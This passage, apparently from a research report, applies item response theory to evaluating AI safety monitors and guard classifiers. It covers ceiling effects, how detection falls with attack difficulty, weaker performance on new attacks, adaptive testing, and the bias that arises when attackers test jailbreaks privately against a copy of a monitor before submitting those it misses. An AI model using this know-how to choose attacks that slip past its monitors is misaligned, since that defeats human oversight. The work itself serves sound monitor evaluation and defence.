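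### Ceiling effects

The Rasch model gives the following detection rates for two monitors with abilities 1 and 3. The standard errors show how precisely 100 attacks would measure each monitor's ability.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, difficulty −2 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Detection rate, difficulty 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Standard error from 100 attacks of difficulty −2 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
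| Standard error from 100 attacks of difficulty 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The monitors differ in ability by two logits in both tests. This difference produces a gap of four percentage points on the easy attacks and 46 on the hard ones. It equals about 1.5 standard errors on the easy attacks and more than six on the hard ones.

The standard errors come from Fisher information, which measures how much a result tells the tester about ability. Under the Rasch model, one attack supplies

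$$I = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the monitor's chance of catching it. The information from separate attacks adds up, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Information peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half, so 100 attacks at the monitor's own level give a standard error of 0.20. At $p = 0.953$ each attack supplies only 0.045, and the weaker monitor would need about 550 attacks of difficulty −2 to reach the same precision. The stronger one would need about 3,800. With only 100, it has an even chance of catching them all, which leaves it with no finite ability estimate.

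BELLS-O shows that monitors can score alike near the ceiling of an easy test and differ widely on a harder one. Its test of plain harmful requests leaves out borderline cases, and nine of 24 monitors caught at least 99% of the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Over all 1,100 harmful requests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and the small Mistral model 92.9%, and Waibl and colleagues found that neither differed significantly from the leader's 94.9%. On jailbreaks, averaged over four collections, the same two monitors caught 88.2% and 74.4%. The Mistral model also flagged about twice as many harmless prompts in the jailbreak test, so a higher threshold for flagging doesn't explain its lower score. Jailbreaks differ from plain requests in kind as well as difficulty, but a buyer who saw only the first test would have had no reason to expect a 14-point gap.

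### Monitors that faced only easy attacks

Monitor A outscored the better monitor B because it faced mostly weak attacks. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated how badly such differences can distort a whole ranking, using eight security products and six types of attack, from port scans to attacks by a state. Each product faced only some of the types, with 500 attempts at each, and the tests covered two thirds of the possible product-attack pairs. One weak product faced only the three easiest types, and the best product faced only the harder ones. Ranking the products by average detection rate gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order, and placed the third-best product first and the second-best fifth. A two-parameter IRT model recovered the true order exactly.

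A larger simulation varied the share of missing tests and the spread of difficulty over 150 combinations. The correlation for simple averages fell as low as 0.24 when systems tended to miss tests because of the tests' difficulty, but never below 0.77 when tests were missing at random. The IRT model's correlation stayed above 0.99 throughout. Averages also ranked systems well when every system took every test, which fits the evidence from language-model benchmarks that ranking by ability and by average score gives nearly the same order.

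These results are weaker support for IRT than they look. Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model and then fitted that same model, and acknowledges that this favours it. The simulated products also had 500 attempts at identical difficulty for each attack type, so there was almost no noise. The simulation shows that averages can mislead badly when the model is true, but not that real monitors follow the model.

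As attacks got harder, every simulated product's detection rate fell along a curve of the same shape, so the model could estimate a product's performance on hard attacks from its results on easy ones. For a real monitor, the same estimate would be an extrapolation, because its detection rate may not follow that curve.

Real tests can be too easy in the same way. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested language models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters as monitors that read the written reasoning of eight models trained to the point of exploiting loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors did better in every setting, though going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little. Cheating was harder to detect in stronger models. A developer who tests a monitor on last year's models may therefore be testing it on easy cases.

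### When detection falls unusually fast

Suppose monitors V and W both catch 95.3% of attacks of difficulty −2. W's detection falls twice as fast as V's on the logit scale:

| Attack difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor V | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Monitor W | 99% | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

No amount of testing on attacks of difficulty −2 would separate the two monitors. A Rasch model fitted to those results would give both an ability of 1 and predict that W catches half the attacks of difficulty 1, but W would actually catch one in twenty.

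To describe W, the model needs a slope $s$ for each monitor:

$$P(\text{catch}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s(\theta-b))}.$$

This resembles the two-parameter model, except that the steepness belongs to the monitor instead of the attack. V has $s = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, and W has $s = 2$ and $\theta = -0.5$. Once each attack has a difficulty value, a tester can estimate a monitor's $s$ by ordinary logistic regression of its catches on difficulty.

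The regression can estimate the slope only if the attacks vary in difficulty, no matter how many there are. Spreading 200 attacks evenly over the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives a standard error of 0.14 on the slope for a monitor with ability 0 and slope 1. That is just enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 1.5.

Errors in the estimated difficulties also make every slope look flatter than it is. With a panel of 30 monitors, each difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.37 logits. Because the same errors affect all the monitors, comparing their slopes is safer than interpreting one slope by itself. The panel should also exclude the monitor under test. Otherwise, each attack that monitor misses looks a little harder, which makes its slope look too steep.

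Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty on the model without any safeguard. Their guard classifier had an almost flat curve because it blocked nearly everything, regardless of how easily an attack succeeded on the unguarded model. A flat curve can mean that a monitor handles easy and hard attacks equally well, or that the scale has little to do with how hard attacks are for the monitor to catch. The second explanation is a real possibility when the scale measures difficulty on the target model.

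The person-fit statistic $l_z$ won't catch a monitor like W, because W's results are more orderly than the Rasch model expects.

### More elaborate attacks are not always harder to catch

Many tests sort attacks by how elaborate they are, which is not necessarily how hard they are to detect. The 2025 BELLS study, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, arranged its prompts by harm and sophistication. It used 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, and turned the plain prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three families: changes to the form of the text, fictional or role-play settings, and prompts refined by an attacking language model.

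*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports tests from early 2025 on five specialised monitors and six general language models, plus one more monitor tested only on plain requests. Attack sophistication made a modest difference to how much the general models caught. GPT-4, for example, caught about 87% of both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. Some specialised monitors found plain requests much harder to catch. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the plain requests, while Prompt Guard caught 55% of the jailbreaks and 5% of the plain requests. (The summary table seems to have these two columns swapped, judging by the breakdown by type of harm.) A tester who assumed that plain requests were easier to catch would therefore have put LLM Guard's difficulty levels in the wrong order.

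The headline BELLS score hides this. It gives a quarter of the weight to detection of jailbreaks, a quarter to detection of plain requests and half to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac14 D_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac14 D_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac12(1-F).$$

LLM Guard scored 0.70, although it missed nearly all of one half of the harmful material. A monitor that never flags anything would score 0.50. The false-alarm rate in the formula also leaves out harmless prompts in jailbreak form, which some of the specialised monitors flagged as often as harmful ones.

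BELLS-O tests sophistication more finely, using attacks that combine one, two, or at least three techniques. The table gives median detection rates and false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates are measured on harmless prompts with the same techniques applied.

| Techniques combined | General language models | Dedicated detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85.3% caught, 2.8% false alarms | 58.9% caught, 51.7% false alarms |
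| Two | 88.6% caught, 5.6% false alarms | 64.1% caught, 58.4% false alarms |
| Three or more | 88.5% caught, 23.2% false alarms | 78.8% caught, 76.6% false alarms |

The most elaborate attacks were harder for general models to tell from harmless prompts in the same style. The medians for these models imply that separation fell from about 3.0 to 1.9. Detection rates alone don't show this, because false alarms rose as well. By detection rate, the most elaborate attacks were the easiest for dedicated detectors and no harder than the others for general models. The separation figures are rough, because all the attacks wrap ten harmful requests and all the harmless prompts wrap a single sentence. Still, a detection curve needs a false-alarm curve beside it, because if harmless prompts look more suspicious as attacks become more elaborate, a monitor can seem to perform well just by flagging the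 style.

### Why do monitors do worse on new prompts?

Young provides evidence that some monitors are strong only on familiar prompts. Young tested monitors on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, of which 1,300 were public (800 harmful and 500 harmless) and 145 were new (135 harmful and ten harmless). Many of the new attacks presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. All nine monitors for which Young gives both figures were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

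These gaps reflect differences both in detection and in the share of harmless prompts, which was 38% in the public part and only 7% in the new one. A monitor that lets nearly everything through is therefore less accurate on the new part, even if it catches attacks just as often. One can estimate the detection rates by assuming that each monitor was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both parts. Because the new part has only ten harmless prompts, an error in this assumption can shift the estimated rates there by about seven points at most.

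| Monitor | Reported gap in accuracy | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 85% | 38% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 points | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 50% | 48% | 34% |

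Most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap disappears, while Qwen3Guard's grows slightly. Young argues that generalisation should be the main measure of a monitor, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be the better choice against new attacks. The table doesn't support that very well, because both wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, and a monitor that flags a third of all prompts will catch a third of the attacks it can't recognise. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many new attacks with far fewer errors. A small gap doesn't show that a monitor is good, since a monitor that catches nothing also has no gap.

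Greater difficulty alone does not explain the losses well. Under the Rasch model, a harder set of attacks should lower every monitor's accuracy by about the same number of logits. But Qwen3Guard's fell by about 3.2 and LlamaGuard-3-8B's by about 0.2, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Some of the public prompts were also hard. Young counted 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten monitors got wrong, and only 145 prompts were new, so at least 146 of the 291 were public.

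Wrong labels may account for some of the drop. One of Young's examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a good monitor might reasonably let that through. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled the prompts, but people who share a view of what counts as an attack can agree on a doubtful label.

The remaining explanations are a different kind of attack and training on the public prompts. Young considers training a likely cause but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts were both unfamiliar and framed differently, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

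Other researchers have been quicker to blame memorisation. As evidence, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector ProtectAI-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark released after the detector. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, so a score of zero means the detector caught no attacks.

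A difference in the kind of attack seems at least as likely an explanation. The harmful prompts in that part of JailbreakBench are plain requests, and they were the easiest for Young's ten monitors, with error rates between 9% and 28% depending on the category. LLM Guard, from the same developer as ProtectAI-v2, also missed nearly all plain requests in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. A detector built to recognise the form of an injection could fail on plain requests without having memorised anything.

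The kind of attack can matter this much even when all the attacks are new. In BELLS-O, the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 caught 93% of a public jailbreak collection but about 18% of the benchmark's own jailbreaks. On the latter, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 69% across groups of techniques, each applied to the same requests. A smooth decline in detection as attacks get harder would not produce that pattern, and a single slope would describe it badly.

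### A test that separates the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, a tester can write three sets of new attacks and compare each with the public ones.

| New attacks, compared with the public ones | What a drop in detection suggests |
|---|---|
| Same kind, same difficulty | Training on the public attacks |
| Same kind, harder | Greater difficulty |
| Different kind, same difficulty | Weakness on that kind |

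With 100 attacks in each set, a fall in detection rate from 90% on the easier set to 80% on the harder one would be about two standard errors. Attack difficulty should be estimated using monitors that were not trained on the public attacks, since leaked attacks look easier than they are. Monitors can be expected to do worse on the harder set, so the drop should be compared with that of other monitors of similar ability to see whether it is larger.

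Developers can run a more direct test because they control the training data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares mathematics models trained with and without leaked test questions, and takes the difference between two gains:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{gain on leaked questions}) - (\text{gain on fresh variants}).$$

A positive gap means that the leak helped more on the leaked questions than on similar ones. The gap grew with model size in two of the three training stages but shrank with size after reinforcement learning, apparently because larger models learned something more general from the same questions. The same comparison should work for monitors. If training on public attacks improves detection of fresh variants as much as it improves detection of the public attacks, there is no reason to discount the improvement.

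An outsider has fewer options. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checks for memorisation by asking a model to fill in parts of a test question that it could not infer from the rest. Three frontier models did this much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. The same check could work for a language model acting as a monitor, but not for a classifier that returns only a verdict.

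### What to report

The most useful result is a curve of detection rate against difficulty. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend such curves for tests with deliberately added hard cases. They worked with image classifiers, not monitors, and sorted the images into five bands by other models' average error.

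The curve lets a reader convert a score from one mix of cases to another by changing the weight of each band. In one experiment, a small network classified 57.3% of images correctly on a test with extra hard cases. Reweighting its curve to the original mix predicted a score of 74.3%, close to the actual 75.1%. The prediction was less accurate when the test also had a different balance of image types among its hard cases: 78.8%, compared with an actual 75.0%. For monitors, reweighting should work only if the attacks within each band resemble those the buyer expects. If the test's hard attacks are jailbreaks and the buyer's are injections, the curve won't reliably predict the monitor's score for that buyer.

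The detection rate in each band needs a confidence interval. A monitor that catches 36 of 40 attacks has a rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 96%. Bands with fewer than 40 attacks seldom support more than a rough estimate. A tester with enough attacks across the difficulty range can also report the monitor's slope and its standard error. With a small test, reporting only the bands is safer, because a slope assumes that detection changes smoothly with difficulty, when it may depend mostly on the kind of attack.

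A developer may prefer a single figure: the highest difficulty at which the monitor still catches a stated share $q$ of attacks. From the fitted curve, this is

$$b_q = \theta - \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

V meets a 90% detection level up to a difficulty of −1.2, and W up to −1.6. At 99%, W does better, reaching −2.8 compared with −3.6 for V, because its steeper curve makes it more reliable on very easy attacks. Testers should therefore choose the level before they see the results, based on how many misses the developer can tolerate.

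The reported limit should also stay within the range of difficulty tested. If a monitor still catches more than the stated share of attacks in the hardest band, its limit is above that band, and finding it requires testing harder attacks.

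## Can ability be estimated when the attackers chose the attacks?

Item response theory can work with gaps in the grid of monitors and attacks, as it did in Kang's simulated security tests, because the fitting procedure skips the empty cells. But Kang cautions that the estimates may be biased if the data are not missing at random, for example if a result is missing for a reason related to what it would have been.

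Attackers leave gaps in the data on a monitor's performance. Someone hired to break the monitor, or a criminal whose attempts end up in its logs, sends only the attacks that seem likely to get through. Testers therefore see results only for attacks that the attacker expected the monitor to miss.

### When can the analyst ignore the choice?

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which an analyst can ignore whatever process left the data incomplete. Let $y_{\text{obs}}$ be the recorded results, $y_{\text{mis}}$ the results the monitor would have had on attacks that nobody sent, and $m$ the list of which attacks are missing. The first condition, called missing at random, is

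$$p(m \mid y_{\text{obs}}, y_{\text{mis}}) = p(m \mid y_{\text{obs}}).$$

The first condition is that the unrecorded results are missing at random, which means that, given the recorded results, the choice of attacks does not depend on the unrecorded ones. Despite the name, nobody has to choose at random. The second condition is that the parameters behind the choice are separate from the abilities and difficulties the analyst wants to estimate. If both conditions hold, the choice is ignorable, and the usual estimates are valid without a model of how the attackers or testers chose. If the choice depends on unrecorded knowledge of what the monitor would miss, it is non-ignorable.

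In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024) apply these conditions to educational tests. They call selection internal when it depends on a test taker's earlier answers in the same test, and external when it depends on outside information related to ability, such as level of education. An internal rule for monitors would give them all the same 20 attacks, then send harder ones to those that did well. An external rule would send harder attacks to general language models from the start, because testers expect these models to do better than small classifiers.

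The analyst can ignore an internal choice if the analysis includes every result that influenced it. For an external choice, the analyst has to add the outside information to the model, for example by giving each group of test takers its own distribution of ability.

Using the wrong treatment can badly bias the estimates. In simulations with 60,000 test takers, the right treatment left average biases of at most 0.05 in difficulty and discrimination. Ignoring the groups in externally selected data made the targeted questions' discriminations too low by 0.15 to 0.20. Adding groups to internally selected data made those discriminations too high by 0.67 to 0.81, because the results that determined the groups were then counted twice.

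Attackers fit the external pattern if, for example, skilled ones prefer well-known monitors. An analyst can then group the monitors by how well known they are. If earlier calibration has already fixed the attacks' difficulties, estimating ability doesn't require this grouping, because a monitor's chance of catching a given attack doesn't depend on why somebody sent it. An attacker who knows which attacks a particular monitor will miss fits neither pattern, because that knowledge isn't in the records and doesn't describe a whole group of monitors.

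### Adaptive testing

Choosing attacks to suit the monitor isn't a problem in itself. Adaptive testing does so deliberately. The tester starts with a bank of calibrated attacks and a provisional ability for the monitor, usually 0, and picks the attack that would give the most Fisher information at that ability. In the two-parameter model, attack $j$ supplies

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big),$$

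where $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance of a catch. The tester runs the attack, updates the ability estimate and picks again, until the budget runs out. At an estimated ability of 0, an attack with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 supplies 0.25. An attack with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 supplies 0.42, so the rule prefers it even though it is harder than the monitor's level.

If all attacks have equal discrimination, the rule picks the attack whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the monitor's ability. Strong and weak monitors then both catch about half of the attacks they face, so a buyer can't use detection rates to compare them. Their abilities are still comparable, because the tester based every choice of attack on recorded results, which makes the choice ignorable.

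Two studies have measured the savings on safety benchmarks, and both tested language models rather than monitors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated prompts on three quarters of their models and tested the rest adaptively. On three of their eight benchmarks, about ten prompts per model produced a ranking that correlated with the full ranking at 0.92 to 0.94 and cut the cost by 97–99%.

Ten random prompts would have shortened the test just as much, so they are a fairer baseline for adaptive choice. Ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 prompts the advantage shrank to 4–21%, and with 50 the random prompts did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

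Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the smallest number of adaptive prompts that could rank ten held-out models so that the ranking correlated at 0.90 or more with the full benchmark's ranking. The last column shows the correlation for the same number of random prompts.

| Benchmark | Full size | Adaptive prompts needed | Saving | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% | 0.73 |
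| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | none shown | 0.97 |

On SafetyBench, about 556 randomly chosen prompts were enough, but 3,000 adaptively chosen ones were not. On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found no advantage for adaptive choice over random choice, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear benefit there and on two other benchmarks. The results may differ because Spagliardi and colleagues judged by rank order, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues judged mainly by error in the score.

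Running a small classifier on a thousand texts takes little compute, so the savings would probably matter less for many monitors. They would matter more if each attack required a long run by an AI agent. The selection rule also depends heavily on estimated discriminations, which are unreliable when the panel is small.

### An attacker who tests in private

Suppose a monitor catches each of two attacks with probability 0.8, independently, and always gives the same verdict on the same attack. An attacker tests both on a private copy of the monitor, then submits one that evades it, or either one if it catches both. The monitor catches the submitted attack only if it catches both, so the observed detection rate is $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

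A tester who sees only the submissions, and treats them as ordinary attacks of the same difficulty, will underestimate the monitor's ability by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.64}{0.36} = 1.39 - 0.58 = 0.81 \text{ logits}.$$

The attacker's choice of which attack to submit is not ignorable, because it depends on whether the monitor would have caught the attack held back, which the tester never sees. Whenever the monitor catches the submitted attack, it would also have caught the one held back.

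The 0.64 figure is right for a developer who wants to know how often the monitor stops an attacker who has two such attacks and can test them on a private copy of the monitor. But it underestimates how often the monitor catches attacks of this difficulty, and it is misleading for comparing monitors whose attackers had different access. For example, a weaker monitor that catches 70% of the same attacks would appear better if its attackers had no private copy.

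With more private tries, the error grows quickly:

| Equally difficult attacks tried in private | Observed detection rate | Apparent loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 33% | 2.10 |
| 10 | 11% | 3.50 |

Giving every attacker the same number of private tries preserves the order of the monitors but changes the distances between them. With two tries, a monitor that catches a share $p$ of the attacks scores $\ln(1+1/p)$ logits lower, so weaker monitors lose more. A monitor that catches half the attacks is 1.39 logits below one that catches 80%, but appears 1.67 logits below it.

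All this depends on the monitor giving the same verdict when it sees the same attack again, so classifiers with fixed verdicts are more exposed. If the monitor is a language model that samples a new answer on each run, with an independent 80% chance of catching either attack, the attacker learns nothing from the private tests and the observed catch rate returns to 80%.

Correcting the observed rate requires knowing how many attacks each attacker tried and whether the verdicts on them were independent, and only the attacker has those facts. A tester who knew that every attacker had tried exactly two independent attacks could take the square root of 0.64 and recover the true rate of 0.8. If the attackers had tried five, the observed rate would be 0.33 and the square root would give 0.57. If the two attacks were rewordings that always got the same verdict, the observed rate would be 0.8 and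 the square root would give 0.89.

### Exams with a choice of questions

Exams that let candidates choose which questions to answer have posed a similar problem for decades. Candidates pick questions they expect to get right, so the bias usually favours them, whereas an attacker picks attacks to beat the monitor. *Problem choice by test takers* (Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler, 1998) studied an Oregon state assessment that let students choose one of two problems. It found that scores differed with the choice, and concluded that high-stakes decisions would need some form of equating.

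That equating is hard. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, concluded that it requires extra data from test takers who did not choose their own questions and were trying their best. They called choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless whatever drives the choice is irrelevant to what the test measures. An adversary's choice is highly relevant, because it depends on what the monitor misses.

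Wainer and Thissen also concluded that portfolios cannot be statistically equated, because there can be as many different portfolios as students. A red-teaming exercise in which people write new attacks for one monitor looks much like a portfolio. If nobody runs those attacks on any other monitor, nothing links that monitor's score to the others' scores.

Researchers have tested how exam candidates choose questions by having them answer all the questions afterwards. *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) did this with multiple-choice questions and concluded that a fair test can allow choice only when the choice is unnecessary. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes a similar experiment with 225 students. For one pair of questions, 20% of the students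 preferred the much harder question but did far better on the easier one. The students who preferred the easier question did better on both questions than those who preferred the harder one.

Weak students were worse at judging difficulty. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can test attacks on it instead of judging their difficulty, so letting attackers choose their attacks could bias the results more than letting students choose their questions does.

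The choice itself can also be informative. Thissen and Wainer (1992) suggested in *Choosing* that candidates' choice of questions alone may measure their proficiency as reliably as their marked answers do. Similarly, if many well-informed attackers choose the same kind of attack, that is some evidence that the monitor is weak against it, although attackers also copy each other.

### Can a better model fix it?

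Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, showed what standard item response models need in order to give valid estimates from such exams. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the choice must satisfy two assumptions once the analyst has taken the recorded answers into account:

- It doesn't depend on how the candidate would have done on the omitted questions. An attacker who tests in private violates this directly.
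- It doesn't depend on the candidate's ability. Attackers violate this if they save their hardest attacks for the strongest monitors.

Bradlow and Thomas warned that the common models do not correct for candidates choosing their own questions. In one of their simulations, recounted by Pena and colleagues, 5,000 candidates answered 50 compulsory questions and chose from 75 pairs of optional ones. When their choices depended on how they would have answered the questions they skipped, the Rasch model made the optional questions look much too easy and also underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory ones. If an attacker chooses instead, the optional attacks should look too hard for the monitor to catch.

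Later researchers tried to model the choice. One model, which Pena and colleagues attribute to Wang and others, adds a personal choice effect $\gamma$ to the Rasch formula, making the log-odds of a right answer $\theta + \gamma - b$. For a monitor, $\gamma$ would be negative and measure how much the attackers' choices hurt it. But if attackers chose every attack, $\theta$ and $\gamma$ appear only as a sum, so the results can't separate them without further assumptions. The model's developers acknowledged that it doesn't give valid results when either of Bradlow and Thomas's assumptions fails.

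Another model, by Liu and Wang, gives each candidate a second trait that governs which combination of questions they pick. It assumes that, once this trait is accounted for, the choice doesn't depend on the answers. This is false when an attacker has already seen the verdicts. The model also needs parameters for every combination. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 questions from 50, and attackers can add to these by writing new attacks.

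*Parameter Estimation in Rasch Models for Examinee-Selected Items* (2017) instead uses the fact that ability cancels out when one compares the same person's answers to different questions. This should protect the difficulty estimates when the choice of questions depends on ability. It should not help when attackers test their attacks privately, because that changes the odds of catching an attack. For example, if two monitors catch 80% and 50% of attacks, the true ratio of their odds is 4, but the observed ratio is 5.3 when each attacker gets two private tries.

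The closest match to an adversary is the Mislevy-Wu model, which *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* describes. In it, the chance that a result gets recorded can depend on whether the answer was right. For monitors, let $r_c$ be the share of attacks that reach the record among those the monitor would catch, and $r_m$ the share among those it would miss. Then

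$$\text{observed log-odds of a catch} = \theta - b + \ln\frac{r_c}{r_m}.$$

In the example with two private tries, $r_c = 0.4$ and $r_m = 0.9$, and $\ln(0.4/0.9)$ is again −0.81. The formula describes the attacker correctly, but fitting a model is not enough, because a monitor that is 0.81 logits less able would produce the same detection rate against attacks that nobody selected. If $r_c/r_m$ were equal for all monitors, the ratio would cancel when comparing them, but it usually differs because attackers can download some monitors and reach others only through a company's online service.

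The same formula applies when the selection favours the monitor. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates evaluations in which some wrong answers are missing, for instance because a question triggers a model's safety mechanism. A developer who left half of a monitor's misses out of a published test would raise the monitor's apparent ability by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 logits.

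### Designing the test around the choice

The tester can't tell from the recorded results how much the attackers' choices mattered, so other results are needed. One way to get them is to have attackers list their candidate attacks before trying any, then run a random sample of the list on the monitor. The attackers then test and choose freely from the rest. In the example, the monitor would catch about 80% of the randomly drawn attacks and 64% of the chosen ones. With 100 of each, the gap of 0.81 logits would be about 2.5 standard errors. The tester can estimate ability from the drawn attacks and use the gap to measure how much private testing helped the attackers.

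How many random attacks a test needs depends on how the attackers choose. Pena and colleagues simulated 1,000 candidates who each picked 20 questions from 50, favouring ones they would get right. The estimated difficulties all shifted downwards, and two compulsory questions were enough to correct this. Their model, which also uses information about which questions people choose together, had an average error of 0.17 logits under the strongest preference they tried, compared with 0.12 when choices were random. Two random attacks would hardly be enough against an adversary. An attacker who finds that a monitor misses injections in documents will concentrate on those, which lowers the monitor's apparent ability on that kind of attack but not on others. The random attacks therefore need to include every kind.

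When attacks are drawn by lot from a list, attackers may leave their best ideas off the list. Testers can reduce this risk by paying for successful attacks only if they were listed.

Another remedy is to log the attempts that attackers discard. Suppose the attacker tries the two attacks one at a time and stops at the first that evades the monitor. On average, the attacker makes 1.8 tries and the monitor catches 1.44 of them, which gives a catch rate of $1.44/1.8 = 0.8$. Once the log holds every try, the attacker's choice of what to do next depends only on recorded results, as in an adaptive test, so the analyst can ignore how the attacker chose. The log should count each attack only once, since resubmitting an attack to a monitor that always repeats its verdict adds no evidence. If the attacker tried both attacks and the analyst also counted the final submission as a third try, the rate would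 be 0.75.

Testers have to set up the log beforehand. Chouldechova and colleagues found that unfair comparisons between attack success rates on language models often can't be corrected afterwards unless the original experiment kept very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own case study. A log also misses whatever attackers do on their own computers, so random assignment is the safer of the two remedies for a monitor that anyone can download.

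Testers can also fill the gaps in the grid by running each chosen attack on every monitor. This takes little compute for classifiers and gives all the monitors the same attack set, but the comparison is still unfair to the monitor the attacker targeted. For example, monitors A and B might each catch 80% of attacks and err independently. If an attacker collects 100 attacks that A misses, B will catch about 80 of them and A will catch none.

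Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how adversarial selection of questions affects scores on language-understanding tests. Their study did not involve attacks or monitors. They used 18 models in turn as the adversary and removed the questions that were easy for each one. Scores generally fell for all the models, and fell further when the adversary was stronger. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries.

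The models' ranking depended on which adversary did the filtering. Some of that instability is probably noise, since scores on the hardest sets were bunched together not far above chance. But noise would not explain why models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary did especially badly. The filtering also kept a disproportionate share of the questions whose labels human annotators disagreed about. Attacks picked because a monitor missed them will similarly include harmless requests mislabelled as attacks, so a person should check the labels before the attacks are used to test other monitors.

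A better way to compare A and B is therefore to use attacks chosen against a third monitor with a different base model from either. If there is no such monitor, testers can collect equal numbers of attacks against A and B, with the same attackers and the same number of private tries, and run all of them on both. They can then compare A's score on the attacks aimed at B with B's score on the attacks aimed at A.

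## Which score should count when attackers pick the weakest point?

A fair measurement of two monitors can still poorly predict how they will perform in use, because attackers who learn where a monitor is weak will send more attacks there. For example, a new pair of monitors, A and B, might have the same false-alarm rate and be tested on so many attacks that chance errors don't matter.

| | Type 1 caught | Type 2 caught | Type 3 caught | Average | Worst type |
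|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 95% | 95% | 60% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Monitor B | 85% | 82% | 80% | 82.3% | 80% |

Monitor A leads by one point on the average, and monitor B leads by 20 points on the worst type. Which lead matters depends on what the attackers will do, and four possible scores account for this differently. Ability places a monitor on the difficulty scale and doesn't forecast which attacks will come. The expected detection rate over a stated mix is a forecast for attackers whose choices don't depend on the monitor. The detection rate on the worst type is a forecast for an attacker who knows that type and can produce it as easily as any other. The value of a game is the detection rate a defender can guarantee when each side chooses with the other in mind.

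B becomes the better choice once more than about 5% of attacks target the monitor's weakest point. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of attacks are of whichever type the monitor catches least, and the rest are spread evenly over the three types. A then catches $83.3 - 23.3\lambda$ percent and B catches $82.3 - 2.3\lambda$ percent, so B is ahead once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/21.

Even if attackers don't adapt, a developer has to estimate the mix of attacks, and a non-random sample can bias that estimate. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) sampled from 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear as others. The error in the average rating did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Reviewing only the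 cases a monitor flagged is worse, because it leaves out every attack the monitor missed. A random sample of all traffic avoids this, but if one request in a thousand is an attack, 10,000 reviewed requests will contain only about ten attacks.

### With one ability scale, the order cannot change

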